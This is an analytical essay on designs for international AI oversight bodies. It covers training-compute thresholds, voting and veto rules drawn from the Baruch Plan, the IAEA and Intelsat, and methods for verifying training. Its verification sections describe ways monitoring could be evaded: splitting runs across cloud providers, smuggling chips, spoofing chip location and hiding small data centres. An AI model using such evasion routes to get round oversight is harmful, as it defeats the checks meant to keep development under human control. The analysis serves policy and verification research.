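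Host states would have to consent to far more than they have so far. The current network of institutes has no such powers, and China is not a member. The British and Singaporean institutes could stop a training run in Texas only if American law made their order binding.

It is also unclear where the threshold should be. Proposals generally use compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins but often discovers a model's abilities only afterwards. The thresholds in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10²¹ FLOP (Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil) to 10²⁵ FLOP (the campaign group PauseAI). The lower threshold would have covered GPT-2, a weak OpenAI model from 2019 that took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, by Belfield's account. The higher one is ten thousand times larger and matches the threshold above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic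 risk.

The strength of the pause power would depend even more on whether the treaty required the network to prove danger or developers to prove safety. The UK institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti adds that a high score on a test of dangerous knowledge does not show that a model is dangerous in practice, since a model that answers biology questions may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. He wants tests that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could build one with the model's help. Miotti and Wasil would instead make developers provide evidence of safety. With today's tests, the network could rarely order a pause if it had to prove danger, but could pause almost anything if developers had to prove safety.

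### Bodies that would train the models themselves

Other designs would give frontier development to the international body. In Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, as Scholefield and colleagues describe it, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could train one above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Miotti and Wasil would reserve models above 10²⁴ FLOP for a multinational consortium. Belfield proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and companies that would carry out frontier training at heavily secured sites. The partnership would start with a pilot project, absorb the remaining frontier projects over time, and leave agreements with adversaries until last.

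Joint ownership would solve much of the information problem among the members, because they would know what their own laboratory was doing. Belfield argued that such a partnership could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than a project run by one state or by large technology companies. But those companies would have to hand over their most valuable work, and the allies would need reason to believe that the United States would share control. China would probably regard the partnership as an American national programme with extra funding. If agreements with adversaries came last, China would have several years to respond with its own programme.

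### The draft agreement to halt superintelligence

The most restrictive design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that campaigns against developing superintelligence under present conditions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out fifteen articles. States would stop advancing towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but would keep today's AI in use.

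An Executive Council would govern the agreement. It would consist at first of the United States and China, which could admit other members, and would act only by consensus. Beneath it, a Coalition Technical Body would run the agreement from day to day under a Director-General, whom the council would appoint for four years, renewable once. The body would begin with seven divisions:

- Chip Tracking and Manufacturing Safeguards would follow chips from the factory to the data centre.
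- Chip Use Verification Safeguards would check what installed chips were doing.
- Research Controls would decide which research to restrict.
- Information Consolidation would receive declarations, intelligence and reports from whistleblowers.
- Technical Reviews would cover the testing of models, partly to see whether the limits were still low enough.
- Administration and Finance, and Legal and Compliance, would do what their names suggest.

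The rules for training depend on how much compute a run uses.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report and no approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with all code and data; approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site; approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving vehicles |
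| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the agreement | Ban, with the same possible exceptions |

In the middle band, the technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it found worrying capabilities. In an emergency, the Director-General could change the limits immediately for up to thirty days without the council's approval.

Developers have already trained models with more compute than the upper limit would allow. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models exceeded the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using these models but could not train them much further. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below current practice.

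To make the training limits enforceable, the draft also regulates chips. Any connected set with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a site that the state had declared and opened to monitoring. This number follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s using a low-precision number format at half their theoretical speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. An undeclared set could therefore be used for a small training run, but a banned one would be impractically slow.

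States would have 120 days to find these larger sets of chips and move them to declared sites, and would update their registers at least every 90 days. The chips could remain privately owned, but a company with a small cluster might have to move it to a larger data centre and use it remotely, as cloud computing customers already do.

The technical body could stop much more than training. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use it could not verify, and factories it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. States would also have to restrict work on better AI chips and research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it necessary here because the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate,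 in a little over four years, a run of 10²² FLOP would produce what takes 10²⁴ today, and developers could reach the banned level of capability with training runs that need no approval.

The United States and China would have to consent to nearly every important decision, while other states' consent would be needed mainly when they joined. The council could amend the agreement by consensus, but the other parties could only recommend changes. A party could leave with a year's notice but would first have to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable, which the United States and China seem very unlikely to do. The draft has a workable approach to Taiwan, which could accept inspections of its chip industry much as it already accepts IAEA inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts those inspections under an arrangement with the agency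 and the United States.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not exist. They describe a possible five-stage route to it that starts with joint declarations and limited transparency and reaches binding limits only later. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to open in September 2026 resembles a second-stage measure, so it would be a real but early step.

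### Universal membership or a coalition

The number of states that have to join depends on what the body is meant to stop. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too, the next competitor might need a couple of years. These are rough figures from 2025, and six months may be too long, given how close the best Chinese models came to the American ones in early 2026. The estimates suggest that a coalition without China could not hold a pause for long, but that an agreement between the United States and China would give them some time to bring in other states.

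Belfield nevertheless thought an agency of American allies more likely, because of the general rivalry with China, Chinese objections to the export controls, and Western fears of espionage. Such an agency could still harmonise standards among its members. To slow development safely, it would also have to keep China behind by denying it chips, which gives China a strong reason to build its own. Belfield replies that the existing controls already deny China these chips, and that his agreement would at least give it a way to regain access in return for verified assurances. This is a fair point, though China would have to trust an agency it did not belong to.

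*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a closely related draft that shows what a universal version might look like. It has the same limits on training but a very different governance structure. Its *Article III* would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference at least once a year, where every party has one vote. The agency's 15-member council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. A majority could approve an inspection, so neither the United States nor China could block one alone. Developers would also have more protection against delay, since a training run in the middle band could go ahead if the agency neither answered nor asked for more time within 30 days.

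The universal draft would be easier to defend to a country such as Brazil, which would otherwise accept rules that the United States and China could rewrite. Those two countries would be harder to persuade, because they could not rewrite the universal draft's rules on their own. Broad membership is useful even to a body that the two powers dominate. Belfield warned of "compute havens", whose weak rules would attract developers as tax havens attract money. The only way to prevent these is to include or cut off every state that could host a large data centre.

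Trager and colleagues suggested negotiating in a small group and a large one in parallel. The small group can start earlier, and the prospect of exclusion may encourage other states to reach an agreement. This seems right for standards and certification, where a few competent regulators can do useful work without waiting for everyone. A limit on frontier training would require the small group to include both the United States and China, but the states most willing to start are mostly other countries.

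### Market access and the middle powers

Middle powers are states with large economies but few or no leading developers, such as Japan, Canada and most EU members. They could influence a host state that has not joined mainly by making safety a condition of trade. Some evidence supports this approach. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. They also point to the EU's 2016 privacy law, after which Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft adopted European rules to keep their European customers.

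The aviation precedent is less encouraging for middle powers. In aviation, the United States and other very large markets use access to their markets to discipline smaller countries. Middle powers would have to discipline the United States, which is also the main host state. They could still influence the companies, as the privacy example shows. But privacy law deals mostly with how a service treats people in Europe, while a rule about training would govern work done inside a laboratory in California. A company would have more to lose by complying with such a rule, and its government would have more reason to object.

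Models are also harder to stop at a border than aircraft. Trager and colleagues admitted that export controls would have to develop further before they could work for software. Import rules would do little about published weights or models that a company uses only internally.

Some middle powers have more direct influence through the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. Two or three companies dominate the supply of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC makes most of the processors. If these companies' home governments withheld these supplies, they could eventually slow any developer that depends on new chips, even one that sells nothing abroad.

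Belfield relied on the same countries to enforce his chips agreement, and noted that they joined the current export controls partly because of concerns about China and partly because of their ties to the United States. Turning the controls against the United States would be a far bigger step, especially for Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, which depend on American military support. So middle powers can probably use market access to make foreign companies document and test the models they sell, but they are much less likely to succeed in using it to make the United States accept foreign inspectors or a halt.

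### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Belfield answers three common objections to an IAEA for AI. The first is that governments agreed that nuclear technology was dangerous but do not agree about AI. He found that the leading states agreed to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and he expected model evaluations to provide the missing evidence. The 2026 talks between the United States and China partly support him, but American officials still describe AI mainly as an opportunity.

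According to Trager and colleagues, a deeper difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that the recognised nuclear powers all wanted to stop other countries from acquiring the bomb, which made it easier for them to support inspections. In AI, the leading states would have to let an international body restrain them and their closest competitors. They share some interests, such as keeping dangerous models away from small groups, but these give them more reason to limit proliferation than to limit frontier development.

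The second objection is that software is intangible. Belfield replied that training is very physical, and projected that a single frontier run in 2030 could use 5 gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people. He also noted that each dual-use good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. This is a strong reply for chips, but it does not help much after training, because someone who steals a model can easily copy it, which is impossible with enriched uranium. The amount of uranium a bomb needs also stays roughly the same, while the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. An AI body would have to keep lowering its thresholds and watching more sites, or try to suppress research that reduces the compute that training needs.

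The third objection is that the IAEA has already failed. Belfield answered that most assessments judge it remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations. Scher and colleagues credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states down, but note that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired the bomb outside it and North Korea did so after leaving. Whether such a record is good enough for AI depends on the danger. If the danger is widespread misuse of fairly capable models, a system that prevents most of it is well worth having. Scher and colleagues worry about a superintelligence escaping human control, and for them even one failure would be unacceptable. This largely explains why their draft is so much more intrusive than Belfield's agency, although both take the nuclear system as a model.

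### Whether company-backed bodies would protect incumbents

OpenAI has itself proposed international bodies. Trager and colleagues' paper has twelve authors, two of whom worked at Microsoft, though a note says the paper does not necessarily represent their employers' views. Company backing proves little about a proposal, since developers know the technology best and may be worried about it themselves. The rules' effects on competition are better evidence.

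A licensing system favours companies that can afford lawyers and auditors. Belfield argued that a high compute threshold largely avoids this problem, because only a handful of very large companies would cross it and compliance would cost little compared with training. This is persuasive at his threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. At 10²⁴, the figure that Trager and colleagues suggested, the rules would also cover cheaper challengers such as DeepSeek-V3. Belfield's other ideas pose more risk to competition. If a company needs a licence to buy enough chips, whoever grants licences decides who may compete. A partnership that absorbs the remaining frontier projects would end competition at the frontier among its members.

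A halt could also protect incumbents. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the owners of today's largest models could keep selling them, while nobody could legally train a competing model of the same size. The owners would still lose heavily, because much of their companies' value depends on future models. But if a halt were coming anyway, the company with the best model when it began would be in a strong position.

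Trager and colleagues called industry capture of standards bodies an ever-present concern. They pointed to the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and divides its general assembly into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power. An AI body could copy this structure to give developers a voice but not a majority. A useful test of any company-backed proposal is whether the body could delay that company's own next model. OpenAI's call for a body able to slow development passes this test in principle. But a slowdown that applied equally to everyone would also stop competitors that trail OpenAI from catching up, so it matters a great deal who would decide when it begins and ends.

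## Votes, vetoes and the weight of leading states

A treaty can give an oversight body the right to inspect a data centre or halt a training run, but the body's members still have to decide to use that right. The voting rule determines how many governments must agree, whether one government can veto a decision, and what happens if they don't reach one. If a halt requires every member's agreement and the United States is a member, the body cannot halt an American training run without US consent. If a simple majority is enough, the body can order the halt over US objections, but the United States may ignore the order or never join.

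### The Baruch Plan and the veto over punishment

The great powers argued about this in 1946. On 14 June, the American representative, Bernard Baruch, presented the Baruch Plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. It proposed an international authority that would run all dangerous nuclear activity and license and inspect the rest. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. The treaty would fix the penalties for violations in advance.

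Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China all agreed. Baruch asked the five to give up this veto only for nuclear violations. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said in the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). His main reason was that a veto could delay punishment when there was little time for debate. He estimated that a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. An AI body would have even less time, since developers can finish pre-training in weeks or months.

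Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet answer in a debate on 14 February 1947, recorded in the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1947). He agreed that violators should be punished, with sanctions if necessary, but insisted that the Council decide this under the Charter's rule of unanimity. He argued that dropping the rule would mean assuming from the beginning that the great powers might be the violators, and would create suspicion among them. He also objected that the United States would go on making bombs until the whole control system was ready. His own proposal was to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing stocks, as Smith (1946), the American ambassador, had reported from Moscow.

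Gromyko accepted that the inspectorate could follow its own rules and take some decisions by majority. On voting, then, the two sides disagreed about who could block punishment but were much closer on inspection. Gromyko's complaint about the assumption behind the American plan was accurate but a weak objection. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union was an obvious candidate to be next, so a control system that presumed both innocent would have had little to control. Similarly, exempting the United States and China from AI oversight would exempt most frontier development.

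The Commission adopted a report containing the American position on 30 December 1946. The Australian delegation at the United Nations (1946) cabled home that ten members had voted in favour, while the Soviet Union and Poland had abstained. The large majority achieved nothing, because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. Some delegates had expected this; according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, they praised Baruch's speech but privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

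The plan might have failed even if Baruch had left the veto alone. The Soviet papers in the collection *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about who should disarm first, a disagreement that no voting rule could have settled.

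### The IAEA's Board of Governors

The states that founded the IAEA in 1957 ended up with a division close to the one Gromyko had described. In *Steering the Atoms for Peace and Development*, Fyhr (2024) calls the Board of Governors the agency's most important policy body. The Board decides by vote, and no member has a veto. If it reports a violation to the Security Council, however, any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions there.

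The IAEA Statute provides two ways for states to join the 35-member Board. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes the production of raw materials such as uranium. If any of eight world regions has no state among the ten, the Board adds the most advanced one from that region. The General Conference, where every member state has one vote, elects another 22 members for two-year terms, mostly by regional quotas. Elected members cannot immediately stand again for the same kind of seat. The leading nuclear states can therefore stay on the Board indefinitely, while most others must rotate.

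Each state on the Board has one vote. The budget requires two-thirds of those present and voting, but nearly everything else requires a simple majority. A quorum is two-thirds of the members, so if 24 attend and all vote, 13 can pass a simple-majority decision.

*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) describes the dispute over seats on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The American draft of 1955 reserved ten of 16 seats for the main suppliers of nuclear material and technical help. India's delegate warned that domination by a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation". Belgium, then a major producer of nuclear raw materials, replied that the agency could not exist without the producers. The negotiators settled on 23 seats, ten of them elected.

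The Soviet Union had a designated seat on the first Board but was heavily outnumbered, since only two other members, Czechoslovakia and Romania, belonged to its bloc. In 1961 its delegates complained that the Western powers and their allies had an "automatic voting majority". They wanted to divide the seats equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral countries, but never made a formal proposal. The Soviet Union still stayed on the Board, which suggests that a great power can tolerate being outvoted. But the agency mostly inspected other countries, and the Soviet Union might have been less tolerant if the Western majority had been able to send inspectors into its weapons plants. An AI body would ask the United States and China to accept roughly that kind of inspection.

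States without advanced technology complained instead about their representation. In 1961 the General Conference approved two more elected seats to improve the representation of Africa, the Middle East and Latin America, but at the same session it failed to elect the African candidate. The Board then invited Ghana and Tunisia to take part without a vote, which some members called "second-class membership". Most states today have no frontier AI developer, and they would probably resent a similar offer.

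Unlike a list of names, the criterion "most advanced" lets the Board replace a state that falls behind. But the Statute fixes the number of seats, and changing that number is slow. An amendment requires two-thirds of the votes at the General Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all member states. The amendment that made room for China passed in 1984 and took effect in 1990. Another, from 1999, had still not taken effect in 2026.

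An AI body would also have to agree on what "advanced" means. Egypt argued in the 1950s that countries claiming nuclear superiority should have to prove it. In AI, the American lead over China looks much larger in compute than in model performance, so the choice of measure would be a political decision.

### Votes in proportion to shares

Intelsat, an international consortium that several governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, gave its members votes in proportion to their investment. Comsat, the company that represented the United States, began with about 61%. For important decisions, the founding agreement also required the support of other members with at least 12.5 percentage points, so Comsat needed only a few partners. The other members had about 39% between them and could not make these decisions without Comsat, which gave the United States a veto.

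The arrangement was explicitly temporary, and members later renegotiated it. One proposal in the *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) would have matched each member's investment to its use of the satellites. For example, a member with a 3% quota that accounted for 4% of the traffic would buy another percentage point. The permanent agreement, in force from 1973, linked shares to use and limited any one member to 40% of the votes. American control thus declined by agreement as other countries used the system more.

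An AI body could distribute votes by compute in the same way, but the United States would then have about seven times as many votes as China, which seems to have little reason to accept this. Intelsat's members put up with an American majority because they wanted satellite links and the United States had the technology. Members of an oversight body would mainly be accepting restrictions. Weighted votes seem better suited to a joint laboratory, such as the partnership that Belfield proposes, where members would contribute money and chips and could use a model in return.

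### Why a member's votes are not its power

A state with 40% of the votes can have more or less than 40% of the influence. The Banzhaf index is a common way to estimate influence. A coalition wins if its votes reach the quota, the number needed for a decision. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. A member's index is the number of coalitions to which it is critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members.

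The table uses an invented body with five members. The largest, A, has 40 votes, B has 30, and three small members have 10 each. The table lists every coalition that reaches a quota of 51, then every coalition that reaches 67 (about two-thirds of the votes), and shows which members are critical to each.

| Coalition | Votes | Number of such coalitions | Critical at a quota of 51 | Critical at a quota of 67 |
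|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, with at most one small member | 70 or 80 | 4 | A, B | A, B |
| A, B and two small members | 90 | 3 | A | A, B |
| All five members | 100 | 1 | Nobody | A |
| A and two small members | 60 | 3 | A, both small members | Coalition loses |
| A and all three small members | 70 | 1 | A | A, all three small members |
| B and all three small members | 60 | 1 | B, all three small members | Coalition loses |

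At a quota of 51, A is critical in 4 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 11 coalitions and B in 4 + 1 = 5. Each small member is critical in three coalitions, two made up of A and two small members and one made up of B and all three small members. The total is 11 + 5 + 3 × 3 = 25, so A has 44% of the power, B has 20% and each small member has 12%. B has three times as many votes as a small member but less than twice the power.

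At a quota of 67, A is critical to all nine winning coalitions, B to seven, and each small member to just one. The total is 9 + 7 + 3 = 19, which gives A 47%, B 37% and each small member 5%. A now has a veto, because the other four members have only 60 votes. In this example, the higher quota more than halves the small members' power, because the two large members need each other far more often than they need anyone else. Yet people often defend a higher quota as a protection for small states, since it requires broader agreement.

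B still has no veto at a quota of 67, because A and the three small members have 70 votes between them. At 71, they also need B. A and B are then each critical to all seven winning coalitions, and each has 41% of the power, although A has ten more votes. If A is the United States and B is China, raising the quota from 67 to 71 would let China block a measure that every other member supports. Negotiators would therefore have good reason to fight over a few percentage points in the quota.

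The index treats every coalition as equally likely, although a small member that depends on A for its security will rarely vote against A. It also ignores what members can do outside the meeting. On the IAEA's Board, 35 equal votes give every state an index of about 3%, but the United States has more influence there than the smallest elected member. A member that can leave and take most of the world's AI chips with it can get concessions without winning a vote.

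Control of information matters just as much. If the other members can learn about a suspicious data centre only from A, then A decides in practice whether they vote on it. The index is useful for comparing formal voting rules, but in AI it will usually understate the power of the leading states.

### Who has to agree to a challenge inspection

The effect of a voting rule also depends on what happens when the members do nothing, as the rules for challenge inspections show.

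| Agreement | Who decides | Votes needed | If too few members vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Executive Council of 41 | 31 to stop the inspection | The inspection goes ahead |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, not yet in force | Executive Council of 51 | 30 to approve it | No inspection |
| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | At first, the United States and China | Both to approve it | No inspection |

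Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all Council members vote against it within 12 hours. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the requesting state nor the accused state takes part in the decision. The test ban treaty gives its Council 96 hours to decide and allows an inspection only if at least 30 members vote for it.

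A member that abstains or stays away helps the accuser in the chemical weapons council but the accused in the nuclear test council. A state avoids a chemical inspection only if 31 council members vote against the inspection, but it avoids a nuclear test inspection if just 22 members do not vote in favour, and many governments would rather abstain than offend a powerful country.

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States or China could block a challenge inspection of its own data centre without support from any other country, because the Executive Council must approve such inspections and acts only by consensus. The universal version of the draft uses a majority vote, which removes this protection.

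The same two vetoes can stop training, because inspectors from both countries must approve any run in the draft's middle band. That suits a treaty meant to prevent training, but disagreement also stops inspections, so the vetoes restrict the runs a country declares while making the sites it hides harder to inspect. Each council member can also veto the technical body's decisions. Read literally, this would let the United States cancel an order to pause an American run already under way.

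Scher and colleagues have a partial answer. They expect the United States and China to check on each other with their own intelligence services, alongside the coalition's inspectors. If the United States vetoed an inspection, China would have reason to suspect a serious violation and could refuse to approve American training runs. This threat may well discourage casual vetoes. But it would not give China any information about what was in the building, and it would do very little for other countries.

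Members may not request inspections even when the rules make them easy to start. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member requested a challenge inspection. An accuser risks a diplomatic quarrel, an inspection of its own plants in return, and embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing. The same rule might also go unused at an AI body unless the secretariat could start an inspection itself.

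### The case for and against vetoes

The strongest reason to give leading states a veto is that they may not join without one. The US Senate seems very unlikely to ratify a treaty that lets other countries halt an American company's work by majority vote. A leading state without a veto can still stay out, leave, or refuse to obey, so denying it one does not necessarily bring it under control and may leave the body without its most important member.

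A veto also protects the states that would lose most from a decision. Most countries would lose little in the short run if frontier training stopped, while the United States and China would lose a great deal. A majority could vote for a halt out of caution, but also out of envy or to extract technology. China might reasonably fear that a council full of American allies would order inspections of its laboratories mainly to learn their secrets. The Soviet complaints about Western majorities were self-serving, but they had some basis in the makeup of the first IAEA Board.

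However, a veto puts the most dangerous projects beyond the body's reach. In nuclear inspection this defect is serious but limited, because the agency can still inspect nearly all the states without weapons. In AI, if the two main host states can each block inspections at home, inspectors will have full access mainly to places where nobody is training a frontier model.

Vetoes also have a less obvious drawback for the states that hold them. The United States would join such a body largely to find out whether China was cheating, and China would have the same reason to watch the United States. But each gets its own veto only by accepting the other's, so an American veto over inspections in Texas comes with a Chinese veto over inspections in China. This exchange becomes less attractive as each side's fear of the other grows.

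This suggests that different decisions need different rules. Vetoes are easiest to defend over new obligations, such as a lower training threshold, because a state should not be bound by limits it never accepted. They are hardest to defend over checks on limits a state has already accepted, where the chemical weapons rule is better because it screens out abusive requests without letting the accused state or a few friendly states block an inspection. Punishment is harder to settle. Gromyko's division would keep the veto over punishment, and an AI body might have to do the same, since no vote can make the United States or China punish itself. Other members could still respond on their own, for example by withholding chips or access to their markets.

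Even under the chemical weapons rule, the United States could refuse inspections. But it would then be openly breaking a treaty, whereas a veto would be allowed under the treaty. Other members could more easily justify a response to a breach. Washington and Beijing will probably resist the rule for the same reason.

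## How a body can see what developers are doing

Once a body has approved an inspection, its inspectors still have to recognise a breach when they arrive. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, broke the problem down into four claims that a state would have to prove:

- Its declared models came from the training runs it describes.
- Those models have the properties that the rules require, such as a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge.
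- Its known data centres have not also done other large jobs.
- It has no hidden data centres.

A state that wants to cheat will lie about whatever is hardest to check. Even excellent tests of declared models therefore achieve little if the state can train an undeclared model elsewhere.

### Declarations and chip registers

Nearly every scheme begins with declarations, which inspectors compare with other evidence. A false declaration can itself count as a breach, which may be easier to prove than a banned training run. Without other evidence, though, a declaration doesn't establish what a state is actually doing. Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on companies' self-reported compute figures, and that none had an independent technical way to check them.

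Cloud companies could provide one check with today's technology. For billing, they already record how many chips a customer used, for how long, and how the chips were connected. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which a developer gives notice before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company confirms the notice before releasing the chips. But a developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to check it, and a customer can split a job among several providers. Ansari cites a model in which a run of 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP appears as 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues doesn't require a report for a run of 10²² FLOP. Providers would have to share customer data to detect the split.

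A chip register gives each AI chip an identity at the factory and tracks it to a data centre and eventually to its destruction. It could show how much compute a state has and who holds it. Building a register needs some engineering but no scientific breakthrough, and much of the information already exists. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and suggests that further work could trace all but about a million of the rest. Locating the chips is harder. Epoch AI's separate catalogue of large data centres covers sites with only 15% of them.

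The obvious way to evade a register is to divert chips before they reach their registered site. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million of Nvidia chips in about eight months. At roughly $31,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips. If each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second in a single cluster, they could reach the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues in a little over two days.

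Chips could also report their own location. A few dozen servers at known places would each send the chip a coded challenge and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. But Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that someone who extracts a chip's secret key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

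### Power use and satellite images

An oversight body can use satellites to look for undeclared data centres without the host state's permission. The most useful sign is cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant, which look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of air-cooled chiller found on hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten report that an image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer detected every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed every site below that.

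Electricity records can also help reveal data centres, which draw high, steady power day and night. The body would need the local utility's help to get these records. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories have a similar pattern of power use, and power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari found no published estimate of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

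These methods work today for large, unconcealed sites, but some proposed rules apply to far smaller ones. Scher and colleagues would make states declare any connected set of more than 16 H100s, but the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect, at about 10 megawatts, is about 600 times larger. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out if a state deliberately conceals it. Their 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public analysis, so intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

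Scher and Thiergart would therefore rely more on tracking chips than on searching for buildings. This seems right for new chips, since so few factories make them, but it helps much less with the million or so chips that may already be unaccounted for.

### Inspecting a declared data centre

Inspectors at a declared site could count the chips, compare them with the register and install cameras to check that none leave. This needs staff and permission but no new technology. These checks would show how much computing the site can do but very little about what the chips are doing, because the same chips can be used to train a banned model or to answer customers' questions.

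Inspectors could use compute accounting to check whether a site has carried out a banned training run. The operator logs every job and the chip-hours it used. Inspectors pick some of the jobs and rerun parts of them in a data centre that both sides trust, to see whether the results match the log. They then subtract the verified chip-hours from the site's total capacity. If too few remain for a banned training run, the site passes.

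A lower limit requires more accurate accounts. At the speed assumed above, a site with 10,000 H100s can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If inspectors can't account for 5% of this, the missing share could be 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than Scher and colleagues would allow for a whole training run. Under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the site could not break the rule in a month even if it used every chip. Compute accounting is therefore much more promising for a high limit than for a low one. An operator could still cheat by exaggerating how much computation a legitimate job needed and using the difference for something else.

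Training records could help inspectors detect undeclared training runs. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that each chip occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the weights it is working on. The developer would keep a full record of its training runs, including the data, the code and intermediate copies of the weights. Inspectors would take fingerprints from a sample of chips and ask the developer to show which run produced each one. They could check the answer by repeating a short part of that run. A fingerprint that matches no record would suggest an undeclared run.

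Sampling works well here because a large run leaves traces on many chips. Suppose a secret run used 1,000 of a company's 100,000 chips and left a fingerprint on each. A random sample of 300 chips would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one chip with a fingerprint. If only half of the 1,000 chips had saved a fingerprint, the chance would fall to 78%. But the method is still at the research stage. Nobody has shown that a developer cannot forge a convincing record, and the chips would need secure software that their owner cannot alter.

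### Devices on and around the chips

Engineers have proposed devices that would monitor chips continuously, so inspectors could visit less often. The readiness ratings in the table draw mainly on Ansari and on Scher and Thiergart.

| Device | What it could establish | How it could fail | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter inside the chip | How many operations the chip has performed | The owner tampers with the counter | Research |
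| Confidential computing, which seals a program off from the chip's owner | That an agreed program produced a certain result | Power use or timing leaks information; a state attacks the hardware | Usable for small jobs; research for large training runs |
| Tap on the network between chips | Whether the chips did the declared job | The operator disguises one job as another | Research |
| Power meters and other external sensors | Roughly how much work the chips did | A small job hides in the margin of error | Basic meters exist; AI-specific methods are research |
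| Limit on data flow between groups of chips | That separate groups could not easily train one large model together | New training methods need less communication | Modest changes to existing equipment |

A device inside the chip could give the most detailed evidence, but the chip's owner has physical possession of it and might tamper with it. Ansari argues that this risk is smaller than it seems, because even a government would struggle to open and alter thousands of chips one by one. The greater danger is a secret weakness added during design or manufacturing, which would affect every chip. China would have reason to distrust a monitoring device designed by Nvidia, and the United States would have reason to distrust one from Huawei.

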